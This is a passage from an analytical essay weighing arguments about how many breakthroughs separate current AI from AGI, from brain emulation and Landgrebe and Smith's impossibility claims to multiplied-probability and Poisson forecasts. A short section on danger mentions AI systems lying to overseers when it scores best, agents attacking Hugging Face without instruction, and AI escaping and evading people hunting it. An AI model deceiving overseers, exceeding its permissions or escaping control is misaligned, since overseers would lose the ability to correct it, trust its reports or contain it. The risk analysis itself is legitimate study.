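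A reader defended Byrnes on the last point by comparing the neocortex to a steam engine. Inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a finished one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. The same could be true of copying the neocortex. Byrnes concedes, though, that hugely profitable inventions rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible. His examples of such delays include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

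The objectors have the better argument about speed, because companies now adopt new methods as soon as they help at all. But Byrnes's scenario matters even if its probability is modest. He could truthfully say that AI is one breakthrough away from superintelligence, meaning that most of the warning people expect might never come.

### Where brain emulation stands

Brain emulation would copy a particular brain into software. It requires a map of the connections between neurons, called a connectome, and a model of how each neuron responds to its inputs. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Lincoln Cannon (2011) argued that emulation would avoid Allen and Greaves's objection altogether, because scanners were improving exponentially and people can simulate a system they don't understand. On this view, a sufficiently detailed copy would think, although nobody could explain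 how.

The maps have improved a great deal since. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. A simple simulation based on it predicted mostly correctly which neurons control feeding and grooming, which is some support for Cannon. In 2025 MICrONS mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about half a billion connections. A human brain has around 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's and more than a million times the volume of that piece of mouse cortex. There is no public sign that anyone has emulated the whole brain of a mouse or a person.

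Models of how the neurons behave are further behind. Researchers published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. Byrnes quotes a similar case from Cobb's book, about the cells that detect motion in the fly. A 2017 connectome of these cells showed whether each connection excites or inhibits, but it could not settle a dispute of more than fifty years between two models of how the cells work. Byrnes doubts that a scan of every neuron and connection in a human brain would be enough to recreate a person, and he expects AGI to come first, which seems likely. Allen and Greaves were right that copying a brain would take a very long time, and they seem to have been right that understanding one would too.

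### What LLMs have refuted

Allen and Greaves were wrong, or at least far too pessimistic, about building AI from scratch. Developers have since built systems that converse, solve research problems in mathematics and break into company networks, without the understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought essential. The limits of neuroscience are therefore no reason to worry less about a hacking agent.

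Developers of LLMs didn't need to know how brains produce explanations, proofs and computer code, because they could train on trillions of words that people had written, including many examples of all three. Some of the remaining steps may not have this kind of help, so the success of LLMs doesn't show that every step can be taken without understanding the brain. Written text and reinforcement learning are both less helpful for abilities that leave little trace in writing and are hard to score, such as learning a job over several years or choosing a good research question.

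Some of the ideas behind LLMs also came from the study of brains. The first artificial neural networks were simplified models of real neurons, and reinforcement learning drew partly on experiments on how animals learn. AI researchers took a few broad principles from this work, which is more or less what Kurzweil and Byrnes said developers would need. In an interview on the website of Poggio Lab, a brain and AI research group at MIT, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas says that understanding brains better would still help AI models. His interviewer repeats a comparison by the lab's head, Tomaso Poggio, that AI today is like electricity after Volta had built the first battery but before Maxwell had worked out the theory.

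People used batteries for decades before Maxwell, and built telegraph networks with them, but radio came only after his equations had predicted radio waves. Some part of human intelligence may likewise have to be understood before anyone can build it. To make that case, a defender of the brain-first claim has to name the ability, as Kokotajlo asked, then show why AI needs it and why scale, engineering and trial and error won't produce it. The best candidates at present are continual learning and learning from few examples. Even if both need a new idea, it might come from computer science rather than from studying the brain.

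## Whether cognition needs a living body or something no computer can do

A computer might eventually take any of the steps discussed so far. According to the biological-necessity claim, there is at least one step that computers can never take, because real cognition or agency needs a living body or some other property that computers lack. This claim goes further than the brain-first claim, since even a complete science of the brain would not help a computer take that step. If the claim is true, counting the breakthroughs left before AGI makes no sense, because no number of them would be enough.

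Its defenders disagree about what computers lack. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sorts doubts about language models by the kind of limit they assert. Some people think no computer can compute human-level language, or that doing so would take far too long. Others think a model could never learn it from a realistic amount of data, that the networks used in language models can't represent it, or that it isn't a computation at all. Guerzhoy found that a surprisingly large number of these doubts are about learning, even when they sound more absolute.

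The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human mathematical reasoning goes beyond what any ordinary computer can do. He starts from Gödel's theorems, which show that any consistent formal system capable of arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose thinks human mathematicians can see that such statements are true. The usual reply is that the theorems apply only to consistent systems, and nobody has shown that mathematicians are consistent.

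### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that AGI is mathematically impossible. They make their case in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), the second edition of a book from 2022. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review by a computer scientist at Smith's own university, breaks the argument into premises. The main ones are:

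- The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and mind in software.
- To emulate a system, somebody needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
- The brain is a complex system, and nobody can make such a model of a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that nobody can build an AGI. They define a complex system as one that evolves, has interdependent parts and energy flowing through it, and behaves differently depending on the context. They contrast it with a "logic system", whose behaviour can be captured in equations.

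*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) restates the argument in statistical terms. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. The paper's example of a non-ergodic process comes from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round. But a single player who keeps going wins about as often as she loses, and a win and a loss together leave her with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what she had, so her wealth shrinks by about 5% a round. Nearly everyone eventually loses almost all their money, while a few very lucky players keep the average rising.

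Machine learning relies on a similar kind of regularity. A model's average error in training predicts its later performance only if later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the cases a model is used on will always differ from its training data, and a low training error does not guarantee that it will perform well on them.

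The standard objection is that the brain is a physical system, and according to the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle a universal quantum computer can simulate any finite physical system, so it could simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that the simulation would need the right equations and the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles. They accept that the mind is physical, but think nobody could ever obtain the model such a simulation needs.

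That answers the objection well, but it turns a claim about computers into a claim about what people can find out. Rapaport points out that "cannot" could mean either that no known mathematics can model complex systems or that no possible mathematics could. He thinks Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but give evidence only for the first. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof, and rely partly on the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Smith himself said, in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022), that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus, which would be one enormous breakthrough but not an impossibility.

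The first premise is even weaker. Rapaport separates emulation, which copies how a system does something, from simulation, which only has to get the same results. An AGI has to perform within the range of human ability, but it can use any method. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers aren't, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be good enough. People also manage with partial models of the world. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this intelligence. If a brain can do that without an accurate model of everything around it, they need to explain why a machine would need one.

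*Why machines do not understand* (2023) compares a machine's partial emulation of the mind to a weather forecast. The comparison supports the paper's critics, because the weather is a complex system by anyone's definition, yet forecasts are useful for several days ahead. GraphCast, a network that Google DeepMind trained on decades of past weather, beat the leading conventional forecast on most measures in 2023. *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) offers a more general explanation, that models handle complexity through probability.

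Their predictions have also done badly. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) argues that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, and therefore no program that can reproduce that behaviour. Rapaport quotes the 2022 book's claim that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. ChatGPT came out three months after the book, and it responds well in many conversations, though, like people, not in all of them.

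Landgrebe and Smith now argue that models do well on tests because the questions have leaked into their training data. They cite OpenAI's audit of the coding test SWE-bench Verified, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. This is a fair criticism of the test, but they accept that a bad test doesn't show that models lack the ability. They also predict that models will fail on constantly renewed material that developers keep out of training. GPT-6 Astra's success on non-public puzzle games counts against this prediction, although Landgrebe and Smith could reply that a game with fixed rules is only a logic system.

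### Why organisms know what matters

In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023), the biologist Johannes Jaeger argues that the architecture of today's AI is "too flat" for natural agency, however large the models become, because agency needs a kind of circular organisation found in living things. In a bacterium, for example, enzymes build the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes together. A living thing has to keep making itself or it dies, so some things are good or bad for it even if nobody gives it a goal. A program gets its goal, hardware and electricity from people.

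Jaeger and four colleagues developed this into an argument about relevance in a 2024 paper, *Naturalizing relevance realization*. Their first premise is that organisms live in a "large world", where most problems are badly defined and any of countless details might matter. For example, a woman who smells smoke in her kitchen ignores the colour of the curtains and looks at the stove, though nobody has listed her options. Their second premise is that no algorithm can make this initial selection of what is relevant, because algorithms work only in a "small world", where somebody has already turned the problem into symbols and rules. They argue that organisms can make it because they have to maintain themselves. Jaeger and his colleagues conclude that agency and cognition are not fundamentally computational.

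But LLMs already pick out what is relevant in many situations that nobody defined for them. A coding agent that reads a thousand lines of error messages usually finds the few that matter. Jaeger could say that people made the real selection earlier, when they wrote the training text and chose the rewards. That is true of where the skill came from, but people also got much of their sense of relevance from evolution and upbringing. A model receives everything as tokens, a format its developers fixed in advance, but a fixed format doesn't limit what the input can be about. The eye also turns light into a limited range of nerve signals.

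Jaeger's argument is more persuasive about goals than about relevance. Models pursue the goals that their training and instructions give them. Jaeger would also expect their poor judgment in METR's tests, but the lack of a quick way to score judgment in reinforcement learning explains it equally well. He limits his conclusion to the current algorithmic framework, which leaves open whether engineers could build an artificial agent some other way.

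### Thinking with a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human intelligence depends on having a body. He thought skilled people mostly don't follow rules. A good driver sees what to do because she has a body, needs and habits that she shares with other people. Programmers who tried to write down what she knows as facts would also need rules for when each fact applies, then rules for when to use those rules, without end. Dreyfus concluded that a computer with no body and no human way of life could not be intelligent in the way people are.

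He was largely right about the programs of his time, which never acquired common sense from hand-written rules. He was less reliable about particular tasks. In 1965 he mocked how poorly computers played chess, and two years later he lost a game to a program called Mac Hack.

Neural networks avoid the problem with rules, because nobody writes the rules. Dreyfus saw this, and he and his brother Stuart raised a different objection. Any set of examples fits many different generalisations, and they thought a network would learn the human one only if it shared human needs, emotions and a similar body. They told a story, probably a legend, about a network that was supposed to spot tanks in photographs but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. Such mistakes do happen. But LLMs learn from trillions of words in which people show what they consider similar or important, and this guides them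 much better than a few hundred photographs could.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies complex systems, makes a more cautious argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She lists four fallacies that lead people to expect too much of AI:

- that progress on a narrow task is a first step towards general intelligence
- that tasks people find easy are easy for machines, and tasks people find hard are hard for them
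- that a program "understands" or "learns" as people do because its makers use those words for it
- that intelligence is all in the brain

Mitchell's fourth fallacy concerns the body. She cites research suggesting that abstract thought uses many of the same brain systems as perception, movement and emotion. She infers that human intelligence is tightly integrated, and says nobody knows whether pure reasoning can be separated from desires, emotions, a sense of self and common sense. If it cannot, developers will not reach human-level AI just by matching the brain's computing power and adding the right software.

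This is evidence about how people think, but it doesn't show that every intelligent system must think that way. Defenders of AI without bodies have pointed to Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind from birth and had never used her hands, yet she had learned a great deal from books that people read to her. Dreyfus replied that she still had feelings and a body that other people could move around. LLMs are a harder case for him because they have no body and can solve research problems in mathematics.

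Embodiment explains failures at physical work much better. Robots still can't reliably make coffee in a strange kitchen, which any adult finds easy, and this fits Mitchell's second fallacy as well as her fourth. But even if intelligence needs a body, that body might be a robot's. Dreyfus and Mitchell therefore give no reason to think the missing step is impossible for machines, unless we add Jaeger's premise that the body must be alive.

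### A proof about learning from human data

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and five colleagues accept for the sake of argument that cognition is a form of computation. They claim to prove that nobody can create cognition in a realistic amount of time by training a system on data.

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as *n*², and intractable if no method is that fast. When *n* is 100, a method that needs *n*² operations takes 10,000 of them, while one that needs 2^*n* takes about 10^30. A computer doing a billion operations a second would need about 40 trillion years to finish the second.

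The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on what people do in different situations. Each situation *s* is a string of *n* binary digits. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ contains the ones a person might show in situation *s*. Ingenia can sample pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution *D*, and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit *K*, for which

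Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + *ε*(*n*)

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and *ε*(*n*) is a small margin that must not shrink faster than some power of 1/*n*. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are things people might do in a situation, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*², Ingenia's program would need to succeed only 1.01% of the time. Her method needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such a program. van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning, and they claim that even this low standard is intractable.

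They prove it by reduction, which means showing that a fast solution to this problem would also give a fast solution to another problem thought to have none. That other problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, supplies pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is a string of *n* digits and *y* is a single digit. It guarantees that either some efficient program below a certain size predicts *y* from *x* perfectly, or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to determine which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, given standard but unproven assumptions.

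Suppose somebody did have a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give the method the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a human behaviour.
2. Test the program it produces on fresh pairs, and count the correct answers.
3. Repeat this many times, and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

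If a perfect program exists, the method must sometimes find a program that beats chance. If no perfect program exists, nothing the method produces can pass the test. The procedure would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. Hirahara's result rules that out, so the fast method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that existing systems are "decoys" whose differences from people show up under careful testing. They apply the same conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way of combining the pieces would be a fast way of making the whole.

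### Which data the proof is about

The first step of the reduction is the weak point. Ingenia's method is supposed to learn from human behaviour, but the reduction gives it whatever pairs Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves describe Perfect-vs-Chance as a somewhat unnatural problem with no special connection to human cognition. Their proof works only if the learning method must succeed on every distribution that an efficient process can sample.

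Guerzhoy (2024) makes this his central objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, published in 2026 by the same journal as the proof. He points out that *D* stands for human behaviour in the informal description but for an arbitrary distribution in the proof. He then replaces "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also show that no network can learn to classify those photographs, although AlexNet learned to do so. It would even rule out learning to tell whether a picture is brighter than average grey.

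The proof does show that there are data that no fast learner can learn to predict, but computer scientists already knew this. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can learn from examples to predict its output. Human behaviour, however, has a lot of structure. A chess player makes legal moves, and a speaker mostly produces grammatical sentences. A learner whose design suits that structure can do well even if it would fail on scrambled data.

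Van Rooij and colleagues' paper contains a possible answer. They gave Ingenia perfect data and a very low target, so they regard their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Guerzhoy replies that these choices made her task easier, but that requiring success on any distribution made it harder. Van Rooij and colleagues also give some weight to the fact that the distributions are not completely arbitrary, because an efficient process must be able to sample them. But such a process could still generate gibberish that no person would ever produce.

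The proof can't be repaired just by arguing that human behaviour must include some unlearnable parts because people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper. For example, a spy who encrypts messages with a secret pad produces text that no machine could learn to predict, but other people couldn't predict it either, so the machine's failure is little evidence against human-level AI. A repair would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour and a proof that no learner's built-in preferences suit that behaviour. The theorem leaves open whether learning AGI is tractable, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that it is.

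His later paper adds a less convincing argument from evolution. He reasons that if no physical process could tractably produce beings that use language, then either a famous conjecture in computer science is false or humanity is an exponentially unlikely accident. But evolution never had to reproduce an existing set of behaviours from samples, so its success doesn't solve Ingenia's problem. Children are a better example. They learn to behave like the people around them within a few years, presumably because their brains start with the right preferences.

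### Whether danger needs real agency

Landgrebe and Smith, whose book is subtitled "Artificial Intelligence without Fear", dismiss the idea that AI will destroy humanity as extreme exaggeration. They argue partly that machines will never have a will, because nobody can model one mathematically, and so can't want to take over the world. Jaeger would drop the term "AI agent" altogether.

Even if they are right, the machines could still be dangerous. AlphaGo won at Go without wanting anything in Jaeger's sense. A system can choose whichever action scores best, and it will make a false statement to its overseers if that scores best. Carlsmith's worry about badly chosen goals therefore applies, as it does to Hawkins's machine without drives. The intractability proof is even less reassuring because it is about behaving like a person, and a program could do just as much damage by attacking a power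 station in a way no human would think of.

Mitchell gave a different reason for doubt in a 2019 New York Times article, where she questioned whether a machine could be intelligent enough to outwit humanity yet lack the common sense to see what people wanted from it. This is a good objection to stories in which a superintelligence misunderstands its instructions, but a system can represent what people want accurately and still act on whatever its training rewarded.

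The defenders' best reply is that such a machine is a tool, and that the danger lies with the people who build and use it. Jaeger argues that debates about AI should focus on the risks of existing narrow systems instead of the remote prospect of artificial agents. Landgrebe and Smith think LLMs are very effective at writing software if people review the output carefully, and they blame outages at Amazon in March 2026 on insufficiently reviewed code. The reply puts responsibility in the right place, but it does little to help people control the machine. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, so rules against malicious users would not have prevented the attack.

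The claim that cognition requires biology is more reassuring about permanent escape. A system that had to survive for years while people hunted it would face the open-ended, changing conditions in which Jaeger, Landgrebe and Smith all expect algorithms to fail. If they are right, it would eventually misjudge what mattered and people would catch it. But much simpler programs have lasted a long time. Conficker, a computer worm with no understanding of anything, was released in 2008 and was still on hundreds of thousands of machines a decade later.

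## Turning a number of steps into a probability and a date

Landgrebe and Smith think no number of steps would be enough to reach AGI. Most commentators think some number would be, and many of them conclude that AGI is far off just because several steps remain. There are two common ways to calculate a probability or a date from the number of steps. One multiplies the chances of completing each step by some date. The other treats breakthroughs as events that arrive at random, and works out how long it takes for enough of them to arrive. Both methods are mathematically sound, but their answers depend on numbers that nobody has measured.

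### Multiplying the chances

Suppose AGI requires ten steps, and researchers have a 60% chance of completing each one by a certain date. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all ten by then is 0.6^10, or 0.6%. If the chance for each step is 90%, the chance of completing all ten is 0.9^10, or 35%. Someone who thinks each step is more likely than not can therefore be almost certain that AGI won't arrive by that date, and a moderate disagreement about each step can change the overall probability almost sixtyfold.

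The most detailed calculation of this kind is in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), which Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders entered in a contest run by Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. Their endpoint was "transformative AGI", meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they took to be under $25 an hour. They listed ten events and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones had occurred.

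| Event | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| They invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| They massively expand the production of chips and power | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
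| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

The first five events, which concern technology and manufacturing, multiply to about 1% and the last five to about 38%, so the low total comes mainly from the first five. The total also depends on the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave 41% for 2100, and Sanders later guessed, without much thought, about 3% for 2053. He thought ten more years would be a huge advantage because companies could build more chip factories, collect more training data and recover from rare setbacks.

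The endpoint matters just as much. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 0.4% is an estimate for transformative AGI by 2043, not for dangerous AI by then. Sanders agreed that AGI by 2043 was far more likely than transformative AGI. An agent doesn't need cheap robots to break into a company's network, and a government might pay $2,500 an hour for a superintelligence. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also thought the first event in their estimate, the one closest to what commentators mean by a missing breakthrough, was more likely than not.

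### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't use this method at all. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains his objection using the forecaster Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put Trump's chances at 75%, and he won the nomination.

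Silver had no problem with the multiplication itself. For three steps, the exact rule is

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A* and *B*)

where P(*B* | *A*) is the chance of *B* given that *A* has happened. The difficulty is in estimating the later terms. A Trump who had won four stages was a much stronger candidate than Silver had taken him for in August, so his chances in the last two should have been much higher than 50%. According to Arbital, even people who know the rule find it hard to adjust far enough when they only imagine the earlier successes.

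If the steps tend to succeed or fail together, the chance of completing them all can be much higher. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AGI is fairly easy, in which case researchers have a 95% chance of completing each of ten steps by the deadline. There is a 40% chance that AGI is hard, in which case the chance for each step is only 7.5%. Averaged over both cases, each step has a 60% chance, as in the first example, but the chance of completing all ten is now about 36% instead of 0.6%. Completing the first step would be strong evidence that AGI is easy, so the chance of completing the second should rise to about 91%.

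The steps on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list probably share causes. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic described better algorithms, faster learning, cheaper operation and better robot control as aspects of a single trend.

Yudkowsky's second complaint is that people treat avoidable steps as necessary. Trump had enough delegates before the party convention, so the fight that Silver had listed as the sixth stage never took place. Similarly, AI systems with good enough notes might not need continual learning for many jobs, and very efficient algorithms would reduce the need for new chip factories. Another critic compared the paper's method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring each quantity to be above average. That gives 1 in 32, but the right answer is one half, because a high value for one quantity can make up for a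 low value for another.

People also tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the range. Few would say that a step they know little about is 98% likely, so a longer list of steps almost always produces a lower overall probability. This gives sceptics a motive to keep adding steps.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected these objections. They replied that their events were general enough to cover many routes to AGI, and that each estimate was conditional on the earlier events having happened. Without that assumption, for example, they would have put the chance of a massive expansion in chips and power well below 46%. They invited readers to enter their own numbers and predicted that few would get above 10%. But an average of 80% per event is enough to do so, and that average doesn't seem too high if the events are closely related.

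Their reply was weakest on events that could speed up AGI. The list includes none of these, but it includes five kinds of event that could delay AGI. The first critic suggested three that could speed it up: an international race, a very expensive AGI that makes key discoveries, and an economic boom that increases funding for the field. If each had a 5% chance of putting a delayed project back on schedule, the total would rise from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it would be around 3%. Sanders agreed that the paper had not allowed for such events and that including them was reasonable.

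Yudkowsky's rule against the whole method is harder to defend. Another reader pointed out that he had based it on only two examples, and nobody can yet check one of them, the chance of reviving people frozen after death. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake by listing many routes to catastrophe. Someone who lists ten independent routes and gives each a 10% chance gets a 65% chance of catastrophe, and can raise it further by thinking of more routes. Multiplying probabilities is a reasonable way to find which step two people disagree about, but the product is only as accurate as the conditional estimates.

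### Breakthroughs as random arrivals

The other calculation sets no separate probability for each step. It assumes that breakthroughs arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per year, in what statisticians call a Poisson process. The chance that exactly *i* of them arrive within *T* years is e^(−*rT*)(*rT*)^*i* / *i*!. Adding this up for every number smaller than *k* gives the chance that too few arrive, and subtracting the total from one gives the chance that at least *k* do:

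P = 1 − Σ(*i* = 0 to *k* − 1) e^(−*rT*)(*rT*)^*i* / *i*!

The table shows the results for ten years.

| Rate of breakthroughs | One needed | Two needed | Four needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every five years (*r* = 0.2) | 86% | 59% | 14% |
| Two every five years (*r* = 0.4) | 98% | 91% | 57% |

Someone who thinks four breakthroughs are missing can give almost the same odds as someone who thinks two are missing, if the first person expects breakthroughs to come twice as fast. If breakthroughs come at an average rate of *r* per year, the average wait for *k* of them is *k*/*r* years, so doubling the rate shortens the wait as much as halving the number. We therefore can't infer much about timing from Hassabis's "one or two" unless he also says how often he expects such breakthroughs.

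The formula assumes that *r* stays constant. More researchers, more computing power, or AI systems that do some of the research could raise it. It could fall if researchers have already made the easier discoveries or if investors lose interest.

The formula also assumes that each breakthrough arrives independently of the others. In practice, one discovery often makes the next possible, so breakthroughs come in clusters with long gaps between them. The formula also treats every breakthrough as one that AGI needs. If the field makes a major discovery every two and a half years but AGI needs only half of them, *r* should be 0.2 rather than 0.4.

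The calculation also assumes that somebody knows *k*. The count may be too low, because a list of missing ideas may leave out the ones nobody can formulate yet, which was McCarthy's point about Mendel. It may also be too high, since Hassabis allows that scaling alone could be enough.

Uncertainty about *r* should make people less confident both that a single missing step will come soon and that four missing steps will take a long time. Suppose a forecaster thinks *r* is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.38, which keeps the average at 0.2. The chance of getting one breakthrough within ten years then falls from 86% to 58%, because the lower rate might produce nothing. But the chance of getting four rises from 14% to 26%, because the higher rate makes four fairly likely.

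Finally, the formula leaves out the time between a discovery and a working product. If developers needed five years to turn the last breakthrough into a powerful system, only five of the ten years would be left for discoveries. At *r* = 0.2, the chances would drop to 63% for one breakthrough, 26% for two and 2% for four.

### How often breakthroughs have come

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander tried to estimate the spacing between major discoveries from history. He lists the main ones that led to current LLMs: neural networks (1950s), networks with several layers (1967), modern deep learning (2010), the transformer (2017), chatbots trained on human ratings (2022), and models that reason at length before answering (2024).

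Three advances came in the sixteen years after deep learning, a rate of about 0.19 a year. At that rate, the chance of two more within ten years is 56%. But whether the last two needed new ideas is debatable. If ChatGPT was mostly engineering and the reasoning models mostly came from more computing power, only the transformer counts as an advance, and the chance falls to 13%. Anyone who uses the lower rate has to apply the same strict standard to the remaining steps, some of which may turn out to be engineering too.

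The list is also debatable. It leaves out backpropagation, a method popularised in 1986 for working out how each weight should change in training. Adding it would split the longest gap, 43 years, into gaps of 19 and 24 years.

Alexander uses Lindy's Law instead of a constant rate. This rule of thumb says that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. The transformer is nine years old, so he expects the next advance of that size in about nine years. Deep learning is sixteen years old, so he expects something equally revolutionary in about sixteen. His figures fit a simple version of the rule, in which the chance that the wait ends within *x* years is *x*/(*x* + *a*), where *a* is the time since the last advance. The chance is 50% when *x* equals *a*, and 25% when *x* is a third of *a*. That gives a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within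 three years, and of one as big as deep learning within about five.

Alexander is answering people who say that LLMs can't become AGI, so AGI is too remote to worry about. He argues that even if they are right about LLMs, they should put a one in four chance on the new paradigm AGI would need arriving by about 2031. He doubts that discoveries are getting harder to make, because the number of researchers has grown so fast. He also doubts that a new paradigm would need long to develop. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but companies spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computers.

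He adds that companies have no reason to risk a new paradigm while LLMs are still improving with scale. He thinks that if the improvement stopped, they would spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already had, then resume scaling with whichever worked.

Alexander is right that a new paradigm could come soon, but he assumes that the next big advance will be the one AGI needs. Lindy's Law gives a very different answer when applied to an unsolved problem instead of the last success. Researchers have known about catastrophic forgetting for nearly forty years, so the chance of a solution is about a quarter within the next thirteen years and one half within nearly forty. Neither starting point is clearly better. Alexander's prediction about a few confused months also assumes that one of the existing proposals would work, and none has yet come close to matching LLMs.

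History has examples of both short and long waits. Russell's example of a short one, in getAbstract Journal, was Szilard's idea of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a day after Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy. The story is a good reason not to trust an expert who says that something is impossible. But Szilard didn't know which element could sustain the reaction until after chemists in Berlin had split uranium in December 1938. The first reactor ran four years after that, nine years after Szilard's idea.

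Nuclear physics also has an example of the opposite kind. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would find a way to control fusion energy within two decades. More than seventy years later, no fusion plant supplies electricity to homes.

Engineering can also take much longer than planned. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite the car companies that promised cars that could drive themselves under limited conditions by 2021. Waymo had a small driverless taxi service near Phoenix by then, but the car companies missed the date. Allyn-Feuer had predicted in 2016 that they would miss it, because so many unusual situations occur on the road. A model of missing breakthroughs would not have predicted the delay, since many engineers thought they already had the main ideas.

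### Asking how far the field has come

The economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, estimates the remaining time without counting steps. In *AI Progress Estimate*, which he began in 2012, he asks researchers who have spent about twenty years in a subfield what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the subfield has covered in that time. If the answer is *f* and progress continues at the same speed, the remaining time is 20/*f* − 20 years. An answer of 10% means another 180 years, and 5% means another 380.

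Hanson thought his own area, the use of probability in AI, had come 5 to 10% of the way to human-level ability. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers he collected from other researchers up to 2017. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, Claire Cardie 20% for language processing, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said that programs had passed human ability twenty years earlier in constraint satisfaction (finding solutions that obey a set of rules). Hanson concluded that, at current rates, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

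Hanson's method has the advantage of asking researchers about the past of their own subfield, which they know better than the future of AI. It also asks about the subfield as people defined it twenty years earlier, so that researchers can't redefine it around its successes. But the answers depend heavily on whom he asks. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applied the same arithmetic to a larger survey from 2016, counting from 2020 in each case.

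| Respondents | Median time to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's informal sample, about 15 people | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, all 107 usable answers | 36 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield (8 people) | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the subfield (69 people) | 24 years |

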